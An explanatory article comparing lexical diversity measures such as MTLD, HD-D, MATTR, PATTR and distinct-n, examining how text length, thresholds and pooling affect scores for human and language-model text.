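The Maas index is (log N − log V) / (log N)², where N is the number of tokens and V is the number of types. A lower value means more diversity. The index is based on the assumption that vocabulary growth follows one particular curve. For text that follows Heaps' law with K = 30 and b = 0.5, it rises from 0.033 at 10,000 tokens to 0.042 at 1,000,000 (using base-10 logarithms), so the longer text still looks less diverse. This change is much smaller than the tenfold fall in the type-token ratio (TTR).

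Guiraud's index stays at exactly 30 in the same example, because dividing by the square root of N fully corrects for text length when b is 0.5. At other values of b, the index changes with text length. The human answers in the Dolly dataset had a fitted b of 0.618, and on that curve the index rises from 28 at 1,000 tokens to 64 at 1,000,000.

McCarthy and Jarvis later compared several of these indices in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* (2010). They recommended using Maas, their own index MTLD, and either D or HD-D together, because each seemed to capture something the others missed. But an index can differ from the others partly because it still varies with length.

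### The twofold length problem

Bestgen's 2023 review tests ten indices on two sets of essays by learners of English, one with 188 essays averaging 272 tokens and the other with 223 averaging 681. He calls the length problem "twofold" because scores depend on text length, and removing that effect usually requires choosing a segment or sample size, which also affects the scores.

To test the effect of text length, Bestgen cut all the essays to the same length and compared each essay's score with scores from a half, a third and a quarter of its tokens. Many earlier studies had divided each text into consecutive pieces. This biases the comparison against HD-D, because if an essay's conclusion repeats its introduction, the whole text contains repetition that no single piece does. One of Bestgen's alternatives takes each run of four tokens and assigns them at random, one to each of four samples,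 so that every sample covers the whole essay.

He summarised the results with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when sample length makes no difference to any text's score. TTR, Guiraud, Maas and a similar logarithmic index all did very badly. HD-D scored above 0.999 in six of eight tests, and its weaker results came from the method that divides texts into pieces. MATTR and MTLD usually scored above 0.90.

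He then left the essays whole and varied the settings instead. For HD-D and MATTR, he used sample and window sizes from 24 to 240 tokens on the shorter essays and from 40 to 400 on the longer ones. The settings affected every index. HD-D was the most stable overall, but even the highest correlations barely passed 0.90, and the order of some essays changed from one setting to another.

In a made-up example, two texts have 100 tokens each. Text A uses 20 distinct words five times each. Text B uses one word 61 times and 39 other words once each.

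| Tokens per sample | HD-D, text A | HD-D, text B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 42 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| 100 (whole text) | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Text A scores higher than text B with the usual sample of 42 tokens, but lower with 50. Small samples mostly contain common words, so the score depends heavily on how evenly a text uses them. Larger samples include more of the rare words, and a sample of the whole text gives the ordinary TTR. In Stirling's terms, every sample size gives some weight to balance relative to variety.

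In practice the effect may be modest. Bestgen checked how well each index predicted professional raters' quality ratings of the essays. Across sample sizes, the correlation for HD-D ranged from 0.29 to 0.34 on the shorter essays and from 0.48 to 0.52 on the longer ones. He tested the difference between the highest and lowest correlations for five indices on both sets of essays, and only two of the ten differences were statistically significant.

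He recommends calculating HD-D at several sample sizes and checking that the conclusion holds at each. For a single size, he suggests 42 to match earlier studies, or the length of the shortest text if rare words matter as much as common ones. The objection from Labbé and colleagues applies to the second suggestion, which compares random samples of the longer texts with the shortest text in its original order. A sample size well below the shortest text's length avoids that mismatch but gives rare words less influence.

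### A penalty for missing a target length

Language models make the length problem worse, because a small change to a prompt can change the length of the answers. Deshpande, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Penalty Goes a Long Way*, using scripts for short videos. They combined 120 topics, ten styles and ten sets of formatting instructions into 12,000 prompts, and gave each prompt to seven models from the Llama, OLMo and Phi families. The abstract gives the size of the collection as over 20 million words, but a later section gives 11 models and 50 million words.

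Changing only the number of formatting instructions, from none to nine, made the length of one Llama model's answers vary between about 200 and 400 words. The answers were shortest at about four instructions, probably because the third limited each scene to 30 words and the fourth limited the script to five scenes. These shortest answers had the highest TTR and the lowest compression ratio (original size divided by compressed size), where a lower ratio means less repetition. The same pattern appeared in every model except Phi-3-medium.

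Their solution, the penalty-adjusted type-token ratio (PATTR), adds a penalty to the bottom of the fraction:

PATTR = V / (L + |L − T|)

V is the number of distinct words, L is the length in words, and T is a target length the user chooses. Three invented responses show the effect with a target of 400 words.

| Length | Types | TTR | PATTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 132 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 212 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
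| 600 | 270 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

When a response is shorter than the target length T, the denominator equals T. PATTR is then the number of types divided by a constant, so adding text cannot lower the score. Beyond the target, each extra word adds two to the denominator, and the score falls faster than TTR would.

To measure bias towards short answers, Deshpande and colleagues took groups of ten scripts on the same topic and, for each measure, picked the script it scored as most diverse. They recorded how often that script was among the shortest quarter of its group. If length did not affect the scores, this would happen about 25% to 30% of the time.

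| Measure | How often the pick was among the shortest (range over seven models) |
|---|---|
| Compression ratio, first 128 words | 37% to 74% |
| MATTR, 32-word window | 7% to 43% |
| PATTR, target 200 | 29% to 90% |
| PATTR, target 400 | 0.4% to 28% |
| PATTR, target 600 | 0% to 12% |

Deshpande and colleagues treat a high percentage as a sign of bias, but a percentage near zero also shows a bias, towards long scripts. For several models, PATTR with a target of 400 almost never picked a short script. MATTR came closer to the neutral range for some models, but for the two smallest Llama models it picked short scripts only about 7% of the time. The experiment didn't include HD-D or MTLD, the measures most relevant to Bestgen's findings.

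The correlation between PATTR and length depends on the target in the same way. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, whose typical answer had 285 words, the correlation was −0.42 with a target of 100, 0.03 with a target of 275 and 0.91 with a target of 400. So PATTR was nearly uncorrelated with length only when the target was close to the typical answer length.

PATTR's dependence on length may not matter to someone who wants varied 400-word scripts. The ten scripts that PATTR selected as most diverse from each model overlapped less with one another than those chosen by MATTR or compression ratio in 14 of 16 comparisons. When the selection was limited to scripts of 350 to 450 words, MATTR's choices had a very slightly higher share of distinct word sequences than PATTR's. PATTR is therefore better understood as a filter that combines vocabulary with a length requirement than as a measure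 of diversity that is independent of length. It is also hard to apply to open-ended requests, where no particular length is right.

### The four test sets

The test sets show what happens when these measures are applied to whole datasets instead of single texts. In the table, the essay in the copied set is again assumed to have 250 types in its 500 tokens.

| Set | TTR per text | TTR pooled | TTR of ordinary text as long as the pooled set | MATTR pooled, 50-token window |
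|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.50 | 0.0005 | 0.04 | about the same as one essay |
| Template | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Random-word | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

The template set looks twice as diverse as the random-word set by pooled TTR, but only because it has a hundredth as many tokens. The template set's ratio is about half that of ordinary text of the same length, while the random-word set's is more than twice. MATTR correctly ranks the random-word set as more diverse, because any 50 consecutive tokens of the template set contain ten nouns and the same four other words repeated.

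The copied set has by far the lowest pooled TTR, as it should, but MATTR scores it about the same as a single essay because most windows fall inside one copy. HD-D has nearly the same weakness, because a random sample of 42 tokens from the 1,000 copies contains only a few more repeats than a sample from one essay, so the score falls by 0.04 at most.

If the paraphrase set has 3,000 to 4,000 types in 15,000 tokens, its pooled TTR is between 0.20 and 0.27. Ordinary text of that length would have a TTR of about 0.24.

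## How does MTLD work, and does it remove the effect of length?

MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of words a text takes for its type-token ratio (TTR) to fall to a fixed value, by default 0.72. In a text that scores 80, repeated words typically bring the ratio down to 0.72 after about 80 words. MATTR and HD-D instead fix the number of words and let the TTR vary.

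In principle, this removes the effect of length. If one text is twice as long as another of the same kind, it should reach the threshold twice as often, so the average stays the same.

### The algorithm

A program reads the text one word at a time and keeps a running TTR. When the TTR drops below 0.72, the program ends the current stretch of text, called a factor, and resets the TTR at the next word. McCarthy and Jarvis illustrate this in *MTLD, vocd-D, and HD-D* with a phrase from Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, "of the people by the people for the people".

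| Word | Types since the last reset | Running TTR |
|---|---|---|
| of | 1 | 1.00 |
| the | 2 | 1.00 |
| people | 3 | 1.00 |
| by | 4 | 1.00 |
| the | 4 | 0.80 |
| people | 4 | 0.67 (factor closes) |
| for | 1 | 1.00 |
| the | 2 | 1.00 |
| people | 3 | 1.00 |

The text usually ends partway through a factor. The leftover words earn a partial factor, according to how far their TTR has come down towards the threshold:

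partial factor = (1 − TTR) / (1 − 0.72)

Leftover words with no repeats add nothing to the factor count, and leftover words with a TTR of 0.86 add half a factor. The score is the number of words divided by the number of factors, including the partial one. In the paper's longer example, a text of 340 words has four complete factors and a remainder with a TTR of 0.887. The remainder adds (1 − 0.887)/0.28, or 0.404, so the score is 340/4.404, or 77.2.

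The program then repeats everything from the last word to the first and averages the two scores. The tapir sentence shows why the direction matters:

*The cat and the dog and the tapir ran to the river, and the dog swam.*

In the forward pass, the first factor closes after six words. The other ten words have eight types, so their TTR is 0.80 and they count as 0.71 of a factor. The forward score is 16/1.71, or 9.3. In the backward pass, the first factor closes after 12 words and the remaining four count as 0.89 of a factor, so the score is 16/1.89, or 8.5. The MTLD of the sentence is the average of the two scores, 8.9.

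As Bestgen describes, programs check the ratio only from the tenth word of each factor on, a rule that these small examples leave out. Under that rule, the first factor of the tapir sentence closes at ten words instead of six. The rule hardly affects ordinary prose, because its factors are much longer than ten words, but it keeps very repetitive text from scoring much below ten.

Published definitions of MTLD differ. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) defines it as the average length of the stretches that end with a type-token ratio below 0.72, with no term for leftover words. Read forwards, the tapir sentence then scores 6 instead of 9.3. *Add-One-In* (2025), a paper on choosing training examples for language models, divides the number of words by the number of factors and gives no backward pass. The PyPI page *Tool for the Automatic Analysis of Lexical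 Diversity (TAALED)*, which documents a free program for computing these indices, also describes the original MTLD as a single forward pass.

Implementations of MTLD can still agree exactly when they process the same words. Bestgen replaced each distinct word in the opening 165 words of *Alice in Wonderland* with a plain noun, then ran the result through TAALED, the R package koRpus and his own program. All three gave 77.83. He had to replace the words because such programs often split or delete them differently, so two programs can give different scores for the same raw text.

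### Why 0.72?

The running TTR of a text drops steeply at first, then more slowly. McCarthy and Jarvis wanted a threshold where the curve stabilises, and chose 0.72. They considered anything from 0.66 to 0.75 usable.

On the curve that vocd-D fits to texts, the type-token ratio of a text with a D of 100 falls to 0.72 after about 108 words and to 0.62 after 200. The fall slows but doesn't stop, so "stabilises" overstates what happens at 0.72.

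If every text followed a curve from that family, the choice of threshold wouldn't change the order of the texts. The number of words needed to reach a threshold would always be D times a constant, which is 1.08 for a threshold of 0.72 and 1.56 for 0.66, so changing the threshold would multiply all the scores by the same factor.

When Bestgen varied the MTLD threshold from 0.66 to 0.75 on his learner essays, some texts rose in the diversity ranking and others fell. The most diverse texts moved the most because they have the fewest factors, so the estimate for the leftover words has more weight.

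The choice of threshold also affected how well MTLD predicted the essays' quality ratings. On the shorter essays, the correlation was 0.24 with a threshold of 0.70, 0.30 with 0.71 and 0.32 with 0.75. Among the five indices, only MTLD had a statistically significant gap between its highest and lowest correlations on these essays. On the longer essays, its correlation ranged only from 0.44 to 0.46.

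Kyle, Sung and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating evidence for the reliability and validity of lexical diversity indices*, found a bigger effect in speech. They scored 1,281 interviews with Japanese learners of English, using thresholds from 0.60 to 0.92. MTLD's correlation with the learners' speaking grades was 0.30 at a threshold of 0.72 and 0.43 at 0.92. They chose and evaluated the best threshold on the same interviews, so the improvement may be smaller on new data.

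A threshold of 0.92 also makes MTLD a rather different measure. With the ten-word minimum, a single repeat in the first ten words closes a factor, because 9/10 is below 0.92. The average score was 13.1, only slightly above the minimum, so this version mostly reflects whether speakers repeat a word almost immediately.

### Does length still matter?

McCarthy and Jarvis tested the measure on 1,584 text units of 100 to 2,000 words, from 16 registers such as fiction, editorials and official documents. Ignoring signs, these were the correlations between each index and text length:

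| Index | Correlation with length |
|---|---|
| TTR | 0.811 |
| HD-D | 0.282 |
| vocd-D | 0.190 |
| MTLD | 0.016 |

They concluded that MTLD was the only index they tested that did not vary with length. It also correlated only weakly with plain TTR, which they counted in its favour because TTR mostly tracks length. MTLD, vocd-D and Maas each helped tell the registers apart, so they advised using several indices.

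Later studies mostly support the result. Kyle and colleagues took the 793 interviews with at least 400 words, kept the first 400 words of each, and cut them into pieces of 50 to 400 words, in steps of five. The correlation between piece length and score was −0.08 for MTLD, 0.02 for MATTR with a 50-word window, 0.51 for HD-D and −0.87 for TTR.

HD-D does badly in this comparison, but the comparison cuts texts into consecutive pieces, a method that Bestgen criticised as biased against HD-D. MTLD avoids this bias because it discards its word counts at each reset, so it misses distant repetition in the whole answer as well as in the pieces.

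In Bestgen's tests, MTLD scores showed no overall trend as the samples got shorter, but the scores of individual texts rose or fell, and some pairs of texts swapped rank. The correlation of 0.016 is compatible with this, because increases for some texts can cancel decreases for others. MTLD also did noticeably worse than MATTR when Bestgen shuffled the words.

The TAALED documentation recommends using MTLD and MATTR "with confidence" and HD-D "with caution", whereas Bestgen prefers HD-D for an overall score. The disagreement is mostly about whether a word repeated 300 words later should count against a text, which a length test can't settle.

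### Short texts and leftover words

If a text ends before completing its first factor, all its words are leftovers and its score is an extrapolation. Even a somewhat longer text completes few factors. In the documentation of LexicalRichness, a Python package, a 57-word sample scores 46.79, so the score rests on about 1.2 factors.

If a text has N words and r of them are repeats, and no factor closes, the formula reduces to:

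MTLD = 0.28 × N² / r

A 50-word text then scores 100 with seven repeats, 88 with eight and 78 with nine. Replacing one repeat with a synonym raises the score by roughly ten points.

Treffers-Daller (2013), in *Measuring lexical diversity among L2 learners of French*, shows how much the leftover words, or remainder, can affect the score. A 100-word text with three complete factors scores 33.3 if the remainder counts as zero factors and 28.6 if it counts as half a factor, a drop of 14%. For a 330-word text with eight factors, the drop is 6%. She suggests that the measure might improve if programs handled remainders differently or excluded them. But counting the remainder as zero factors while still including its words in the text length would inflate the score.

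The formula for partial factors probably isn't quite right, because it assumes that TTR falls in a straight line from 1 to 0.72, whereas it usually falls fastest at the start. A text that followed the vocd-D curve with a D of 100 would need 108 words to reach the threshold. If we cut that text to 50 words, the formula gives an estimate of 82, and at 20 words it gives 67.

This would make short texts score too low, but the studies that tested it found that they score slightly higher. Treffers-Daller took 300 words from the middle of 30 stories told in French and scored them whole, in halves and in thirds. The average MTLD was 35.6 for 100-word pieces, 34.6 for 150 words and 34.0 for 300. One likely reason is that the running TTR of a real text fluctuates, and a brief dip below 0.72 closes a factor early. Longer texts have more complete factors that can be cut short this way. The two errors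 partly offset each other, which may be why MTLD appears so stable.

Recommended minimum lengths vary. According to PyPI's summary of the research, Koizumi and a colleague found in two 2012 studies, using recordings of 20 and 38 speakers, that scores settled at around 100 words. In a 2021 study of 4,542 essays by Asian learners of English, Zenker and Kyle found that 50 words were enough. *PSI-Bench* (2026), which evaluates chatbots that play patients with depression, excludes conversations with fewer than 100 words from the patient.

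These limits apply to averages over many texts. The average of thousands of 50-word texts can be steady even though each text's score is mostly noise. The limits also come mainly from studies of learners, who repeat themselves sooner than fluent writers. In Kyle and colleagues' interviews the average score was 39, so a 50-word extract usually contained a complete factor. An extract of that length from a text that scores 110 would contain no complete factor.

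### Versions without a remainder

Two variants of MTLD start a new factor at every word instead of only after the previous one ends. From each starting word, the program counts how many words it takes for the type-token ratio to fall below 0.72, then averages the counts.

The first variant, moving-average bidirectional MTLD, stops when too few words remain to complete a factor, then repeats the process backwards. The second, wrap-around MTLD or MTLD-W, returns to the beginning of the text when it reaches the end, so every factor is complete. Bestgen reports that MTLD-W and the original give highly correlated scores, but he kept the original for his tests because few studies had used the newer MTLD-W.

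Bestgen objects to using wrapping to repair MATTR because joining the end of a text to its beginning affects short texts more than long ones, which makes the score depend on length again. MTLD-W has the same problem, but worse. If a text is too short for its TTR to fall to 0.72, the program reads past the point where it started, and every word from there on is a repeat. The score is then roughly the number of types divided by 0.72, so it is little more than a count of the vocabulary. A 20-word text with 19 types scores 27 and a 40-word text with 38 types scores 53, though both have the same TTR.

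### Other languages

McCarthy and Jarvis developed MTLD on English, where most words have few forms. French verbs and adjectives have many, so a program that counts each form as a new type finds fewer repeats. Treffers-Daller scored 64 French stories before and after reducing words to their dictionary forms, and the average MTLD fell 24%, from 40.3 to 30.6. Vocd-D fell about 36%.

A higher MTLD score in one language than in another may only reflect a difference in grammar. *GHTM* (2025) reports a mean MTLD of 94.43 for a collection of Bengali textbooks and presents this as a sign of strong lexical diversity. But Bengali verbs and nouns take many endings, so the score can't be compared with English scores unless the words in both datasets are reduced to their base forms in the same way.

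MTLD was also a weaker guide to ability in French than HD-D. Treffers-Daller gave the storytellers a gap-filling test of general French, and their scores correlated at 0.57 with MTLD and 0.79 with HD-D. Length could explain part of that difference, since HD-D rose with length in her study and the better speakers told longer stories.

### Applying MTLD to a dataset

A dataset builder can score each text and average the results, or join all the texts and score them as one. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023), a paper on programs that imitate customers, says that MTLD works consistently at both levels because it corrects for length. The scores do stay on the same scale, but a builder can't assume that either approach is reliable.

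Averaging works poorly on short texts. By the formula above, a 20-word request scores 112 with one repeated word, 56 with two and 37 with three. With no repeats, the number of factors is zero and the score is undefined. A program has to drop such texts or give them an arbitrary value, and a set of short instructions may contain many of them.

A few extreme texts can also affect average MTLD, because it has no upper limit, unlike most indices, which are ratios that cannot exceed 1. Bestgen found that MTLD scores were clearly skewed in both sets of essays, and that taking logarithms fixed this. In the Bengali textbooks, the mean was 94 but scores went as high as 479. A median, or an average of the logarithms, would describe a typical text better.

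Joining the texts avoids the undefined scores but makes the result depend on their order. Suppose a dataset has 50 ten-word texts that share no words, and each occurs twice. If the two copies of each text are adjacent, the ratio falls below 0.72 about every 20 words, and MTLD is about 20. If all 50 texts come first and all the copies follow, the first 500 words contain no repeats, and the ratio doesn't fall below 0.72 until word 695. The remaining 305 words contain no repeats among themselves, so they add nothing to the factor count, and MTLD is 1,000.

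Order matters much less for long texts with similar wording. Treffers-Daller's storytellers each told two stories, and reversing the order of the stories in nine transcripts changed the average MTLD by 0.05. But datasets are often sorted by topic, source or generating prompt, which puts similar texts side by side and lowers the score. Shuffling the texts several times and averaging the scores removes the effect of the original order.

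Shuffling the texts doesn't let MTLD detect repetition over longer distances, though. With factors of 80 words and texts of 20 words, the program compares each text with only a few neighbours, and with 500-word texts it almost never compares one with another. A thousand essays that open with the same sentence would get the same score as a thousand with different openings, as long as the words within each opening were equally varied.

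### The four test sets

For the copied set, suppose the essay scores 100 on its own.

| Set | Score of each text | Score of all texts joined |
|---|---|---|
| Copied | 100 | about 100 |
| Template | undefined | 8, or 10 with the ten-word minimum |
| Paraphrase | 63 with one repeat, 32 with two (15-word sentences) | probably similar to ordinary prose |
| Random-word | about 28,000 at a TTR of 0.995 | about 35,000 |

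A thousand copies of one essay get about the same MTLD score as the single essay, whether the copies are scored separately or joined into one text. In the joined text, almost every factor begins and ends within one copy, so repetition across copies barely affects the score. A thousand different essays, each as lexically diverse as the original, would also score about the same.

MTLD works better on the template set. "Write a poem about X" repeats no words, so no single text has a score, but the repetition shows up when the texts are joined. Every request uses the same four words, so any ten consecutive words contain only six types. The score is about as low as the software can give, which is a fair result for this dataset.

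When the paraphrases are joined into one text, the MTLD score depends on how often neighbouring sentences share words. The paraphrases state the same fact in very different words, so the repeats are mostly common words like "the" and "of", as in any prose. A reader couldn't tell from the score that every sentence says water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude.

The random-word set gets the most absurd scores. Human prose usually scores from the tens to the low hundreds, because common words like "the" keep repeating. A 500-word text drawn at random from 50,000 equally likely words has about 2.5 repeats on average, which gives a TTR of 0.995. Its leftover words count as 0.005/0.28, or about 0.018, of a factor, so it scores about 500/0.018, or 28,000. One more repeat lowers the score by thousands, from 35,000 with two repeats to about 23,300 with three. About 80 of the 1,000 texts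 have no repeats, so they have no score.

When the random texts are joined together, they reach the threshold only after about 35,000 words. Even one such text would distort the average of a normal dataset. If 999 texts scored 80 and one scored 28,000, the average would be 108, and the dataset would look more diverse only because it included one text of gibberish.

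## What does distinct-n measure when it is applied to a whole dataset?

Distinct-n extends the type-token ratio (TTR) from single words to word sequences. It is the number of different n-grams in a set of texts divided by the total number of n-grams, so pooled distinct-1 is the pooled TTR. Researchers usually report one figure for all of a model's outputs. That figure falls when a phrase recurs in texts that are far apart in the dataset. MTLD and moving averages do not detect this kind of repetition.

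### Origin in chatbot research

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) introduced the measure in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*. Chatbots of the time gave the same bland replies to almost any message. In one of their models, trained on film subtitles, four lines such as "I don't know" and "Oh my god" made up 32% of all replies. The model chose the most probable reply given the message, and a line that suits every message is always fairly probable. Their main remedy was to re-rank candidate replies by how well each one predicted the message it answered.

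To show that this worked, they counted the different words and bigrams in all the replies. They divided both counts by the number of tokens, because a raw count would have favoured models that write long replies. These are the scores on Twitter conversations:

| System | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard neural model | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Neural model with re-ranking | 0.051 | 0.270 |
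| Older system that "translates" a message into a reply | 0.098 | 0.351 |

Re-ranking more than doubled both scores, though the older system still scored highest. But human judges, who were asked to prefer replies specific to the message, preferred the re-ranked model to both of the others, by a much wider margin over the older system than over the standard model.

The researchers also forced the candidate replies to differ from one another. This produced changes like "I haven't a clue" in place of "I don't know", which raise distinct-n without making the chatbot more interesting.

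### Two denominators and several ways to pool

Take a dataset of three short texts:

*the cat sat* / *the cat ran* / *the dog ran*

The example dataset has nine tokens and five types, so pooled distinct-1 is 5/9. It has six bigrams, of which five are different because "the cat" occurs twice. Dividing by the number of bigrams gives a distinct-2 of 5/6, while dividing by the number of tokens, as Li and colleagues did, gives 5/9.

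| Version | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, divided by all n-grams | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Pooled, divided by all tokens | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Texts joined into one string, divided by all n-grams | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Average of the per-text scores, divided by all n-grams | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Joining the texts raises distinct-2 because it creates two bigrams, "sat the" and "ran the", that no text contains. The per-text average is 1, the maximum, because no text repeats a word.

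Dividing by the number of tokens also keeps the maximum score below 1. A text of L tokens has only L − n + 1 n-grams, so distinct-2 can't exceed 0.67 for three-word texts or 0.90 for ten-word texts.

Researchers often don't say which version they used. *DLVGen* (2021) and *Adaptive Bridge between Training and Inference for Dialogue* (2021), two chatbot papers, both define the measure as the number of distinct unigrams and bigrams in the generated text, without giving a denominator or a rule for pooling. Sometimes the version can be inferred from the scores. *Hello Again! LLM-powered Personalized Agent for Long-term Dialogue* (2024) reports distinct-1 between 78% and 86%, whereas the pooled scores in another chatbot study, discussed below, are between 1% and 5%. Scores as high as 78% are almost certainly per-reply averages, since common words recur across a large pool of replies. The same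 paper reports a distinct-3 of 97.5%. If the denominator were the number of tokens, replies would have to average at least 79 words to score that high, so it was probably the number of n-grams.

A distinct-n score can be hard to explain even when the paper fully defines the metric. *DialogWAE* specifies n-grams as the denominator and reports both per-reply and pooled scores. On telephone conversations, its HRED baseline has a per-reply distinct-1 of 0.813 but a distinct-2 of 0.452. In a single reply, every distinct word except perhaps the last one starts at least one distinct bigram, so distinct-2 can hardly fall below distinct-1. One possible explanation is that many replies were a single word, like "yeah", which contains no bigrams, and the program may have scored these replies as zero.

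### Length, number of texts and the choice of n

Pooled distinct-1 is a type-token ratio, so it falls as a dataset grows, whether through more texts or longer ones. Scores for longer n-grams also fall, but more slowly. Dividing by the number of tokens was meant to avoid favoring long replies, but it favors short ones.

In *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) showed on sets of 2,000 sentences that the score falls as sentences get longer, even for artificial text in which the probability of each word never changed. They point out that developers can easily raise a chatbot's distinct-1 score by adjusting a setting that shortens its replies, without making its wording more varied.

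The choice of n matters at least as much. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired writers to produce argumentative essays on ten topics. They wrote 100 essays alone, 100 with suggestions from GPT-3, and 100 with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained further on human feedback. These are the shares of distinct n-grams in two of the groups:

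| n | Alone | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.602 | 0.579 |
| 3 | 0.898 | 0.869 |
| 4 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| 5 | 0.991 | 0.977 |

The same unaided essays look very repetitive at n = 1 and almost free of repetition at n = 5. Distinct-1 barely separates the groups because it mostly reflects the common words that every writer needs. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the share of repeats, which makes the difference clearer. At n = 5, repeats make up 0.9% of the 5-grams in the unaided essays and 2.3% in the InstructGPT essays, about two and a half times as much. A gap of 0.014 between two scores near 1 can therefore be a large difference in how often writers reuse phrases.

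### Fixed samples and sums

Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, control for length by scoring the same number of n-grams from every model. For each n, they draw 40,000 n-grams at random from each model's pooled outputs and compute the share that are distinct. Their measure, Unique-n, is the average of these shares for n = 1, 2 and 3.

Computing distinct-n on a sample of 40,000 n-grams from the whole dataset detects repetition between outputs. In the copied set, the essay has only 499 bigrams, so the sample contains at most 499 different ones and distinct-2 is at most about 0.012. But the method can't be used on datasets with fewer than 40,000 n-grams, and scores from different sample sizes aren't comparable.

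The n-gram diversity score, which *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* includes in its comparison, combines several values of n. It joins all the texts into one string and adds distinct-1 through distinct-4, so the maximum is 4. For Padmakumar and He's essays, the four values add up to 2.59 for the unaided group and 2.52 for the InstructGPT group.

The sum still depends on text length. A set of 500 news articles averaging 452 words scored 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles scored 3.04. Summaries by a model called StableLM, which averaged 133 words, scored 2.67. Because the summaries are shorter, their slightly higher score doesn't show that StableLM writes more varied prose than journalists. Cutting every text to the same length fixes the problem, but adding a new, shorter source then requires recomputing all the earlier scores.

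*Cohesive Conversations* (2024), a paper on simulated dialogue between several characters, uses a model to summarise each dialogue and computes distinct-n on the summaries instead of the full dialogues. This reduces the effect of long dialogues and is meant to show whether the topics vary. But the score depends partly on the summariser, which may describe different conversations in the same stock phrases.

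### Adjusting for the expected number of types

Liu and colleagues replaced the denominator altogether. Their expectation-adjusted distinct score (EAD) divides the number of types by the number we would expect in random text of the same length:

EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here N is the number of types, C is the number of tokens, and V is the size of a reference vocabulary. They suggest setting V to 30,522, the vocabulary size of the language model BERT. If every token is an independent draw from V equally likely words, the chance that a given word never appears in C tokens is ((V − 1)/V)^C. Subtracting this from one gives the chance that the word appears at least once, and multiplying by V gives the expected number of types.

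For example, AdaLab, one of the chatbot training methods tested, produced 5,800 replies to everyday conversations. They averaged 11.3 words, for a total of about 65,500 tokens. AdaLab's distinct-1 was 3.96%, which implies about 2,600 types. Random text of that length would have about 27,000 types, so AdaLab's EAD is 2,600 / 27,000, or 9.6%.

Real language is nothing like random draws from equally likely words. The method assumes that the expected number of types in real text is roughly a constant share of the number in random text. We can check this with Heaps' law, using the same constants as before for ordinary text (K = 30 and b = 0.5):

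| Tokens | Types | distinct-1 | Types expected in random text | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 0.30 | 8,500 | 0.35 |
| 20,000 | 4,200 | 0.21 | 14,700 | 0.29 |
| 60,000 | 7,300 | 0.12 | 26,200 | 0.28 |
| 200,000 | 13,400 | 0.07 | 30,500 | 0.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 0.03 | 30,500 | 0.98 |

Between 20,000 and 60,000 tokens, EAD barely changes while distinct-1 falls by almost half. Two thousand sentences of 10 to 30 words fall in that range, which may be why EAD looked stable in the experiments. In much larger datasets the denominator levels off at V, so EAD becomes proportional to the number of types and rises with length.

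The choice of V also matters more than Liu and colleagues suggest. They write that it makes little difference above about 30,000, but raising V to 50,000 would cut AdaLab's score from 9.6% to 7.1%. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same V and similar numbers of tokens. Liu and colleagues also found that EAD still fell with length on Twitter data, and advise checking how it behaves on the training data first.

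The test of EAD against human judgement covered ten training methods, including AdaLab. Crowdworkers rated the diversity of sets of 15 replies from each method, and the average ratings were then correlated with the automatic scores on two datasets. Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves, while Spearman's and Kendall's use only the order of the methods.

| Correlation with ratings | Everyday dialogue: distinct-1 | Everyday dialogue: EAD | Film subtitles: distinct-1 | Film subtitles: EAD |
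|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Spearman | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Kendall | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

EAD does better in every row, and some individual cases make sense. For example, two methods tied on everyday dialogue with a distinct-1 of 2.35%, but EAD and the human raters both scored the one with longer replies as more diverse.

The evidence is still thin because each correlation rests on ten points, and on everyday dialogue AdaLab is far ahead of the rest on every measure. Without AdaLab, the Pearson correlations on everyday dialogue drop to about 0.34 for distinct-1 and 0.40 for EAD. The instructions also told raters not to count distinct words, because longer sentences make it harder to add new ones. Raters who followed them were already making the kind of adjustment that EAD makes.

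### Models compared with their training data

Distinct-n is more reliable when the number and length of the texts are the same on both sides. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, set up such a comparison. They used three families of open models whose training data is public: OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo. From each corpus they took paragraphs, kept the first three tokens as a prefix, and recorded the next two tokens as the real continuation. The model then continued the same prefixes in three ways:

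- Greedy decoding always picks the most probable next token.
- Nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%.
- Ancestral sampling draws from all tokens in proportion to their probabilities.

These are the results for an OLMo model with about a billion parameters:

| Continuations | distinct-2, 10,000 samples | distinct-2, 20,000 samples | distinct-3, 10,000 samples | distinct-3, 20,000 samples |
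|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0.769 | 0.709 | 0.964 | 0.946 |
| Ancestral sampling | 0.627 | 0.558 | 0.917 | 0.883 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.588 | 0.516 | 0.889 | 0.847 |
| Greedy decoding | 0.337 | 0.276 | 0.538 | 0.465 |

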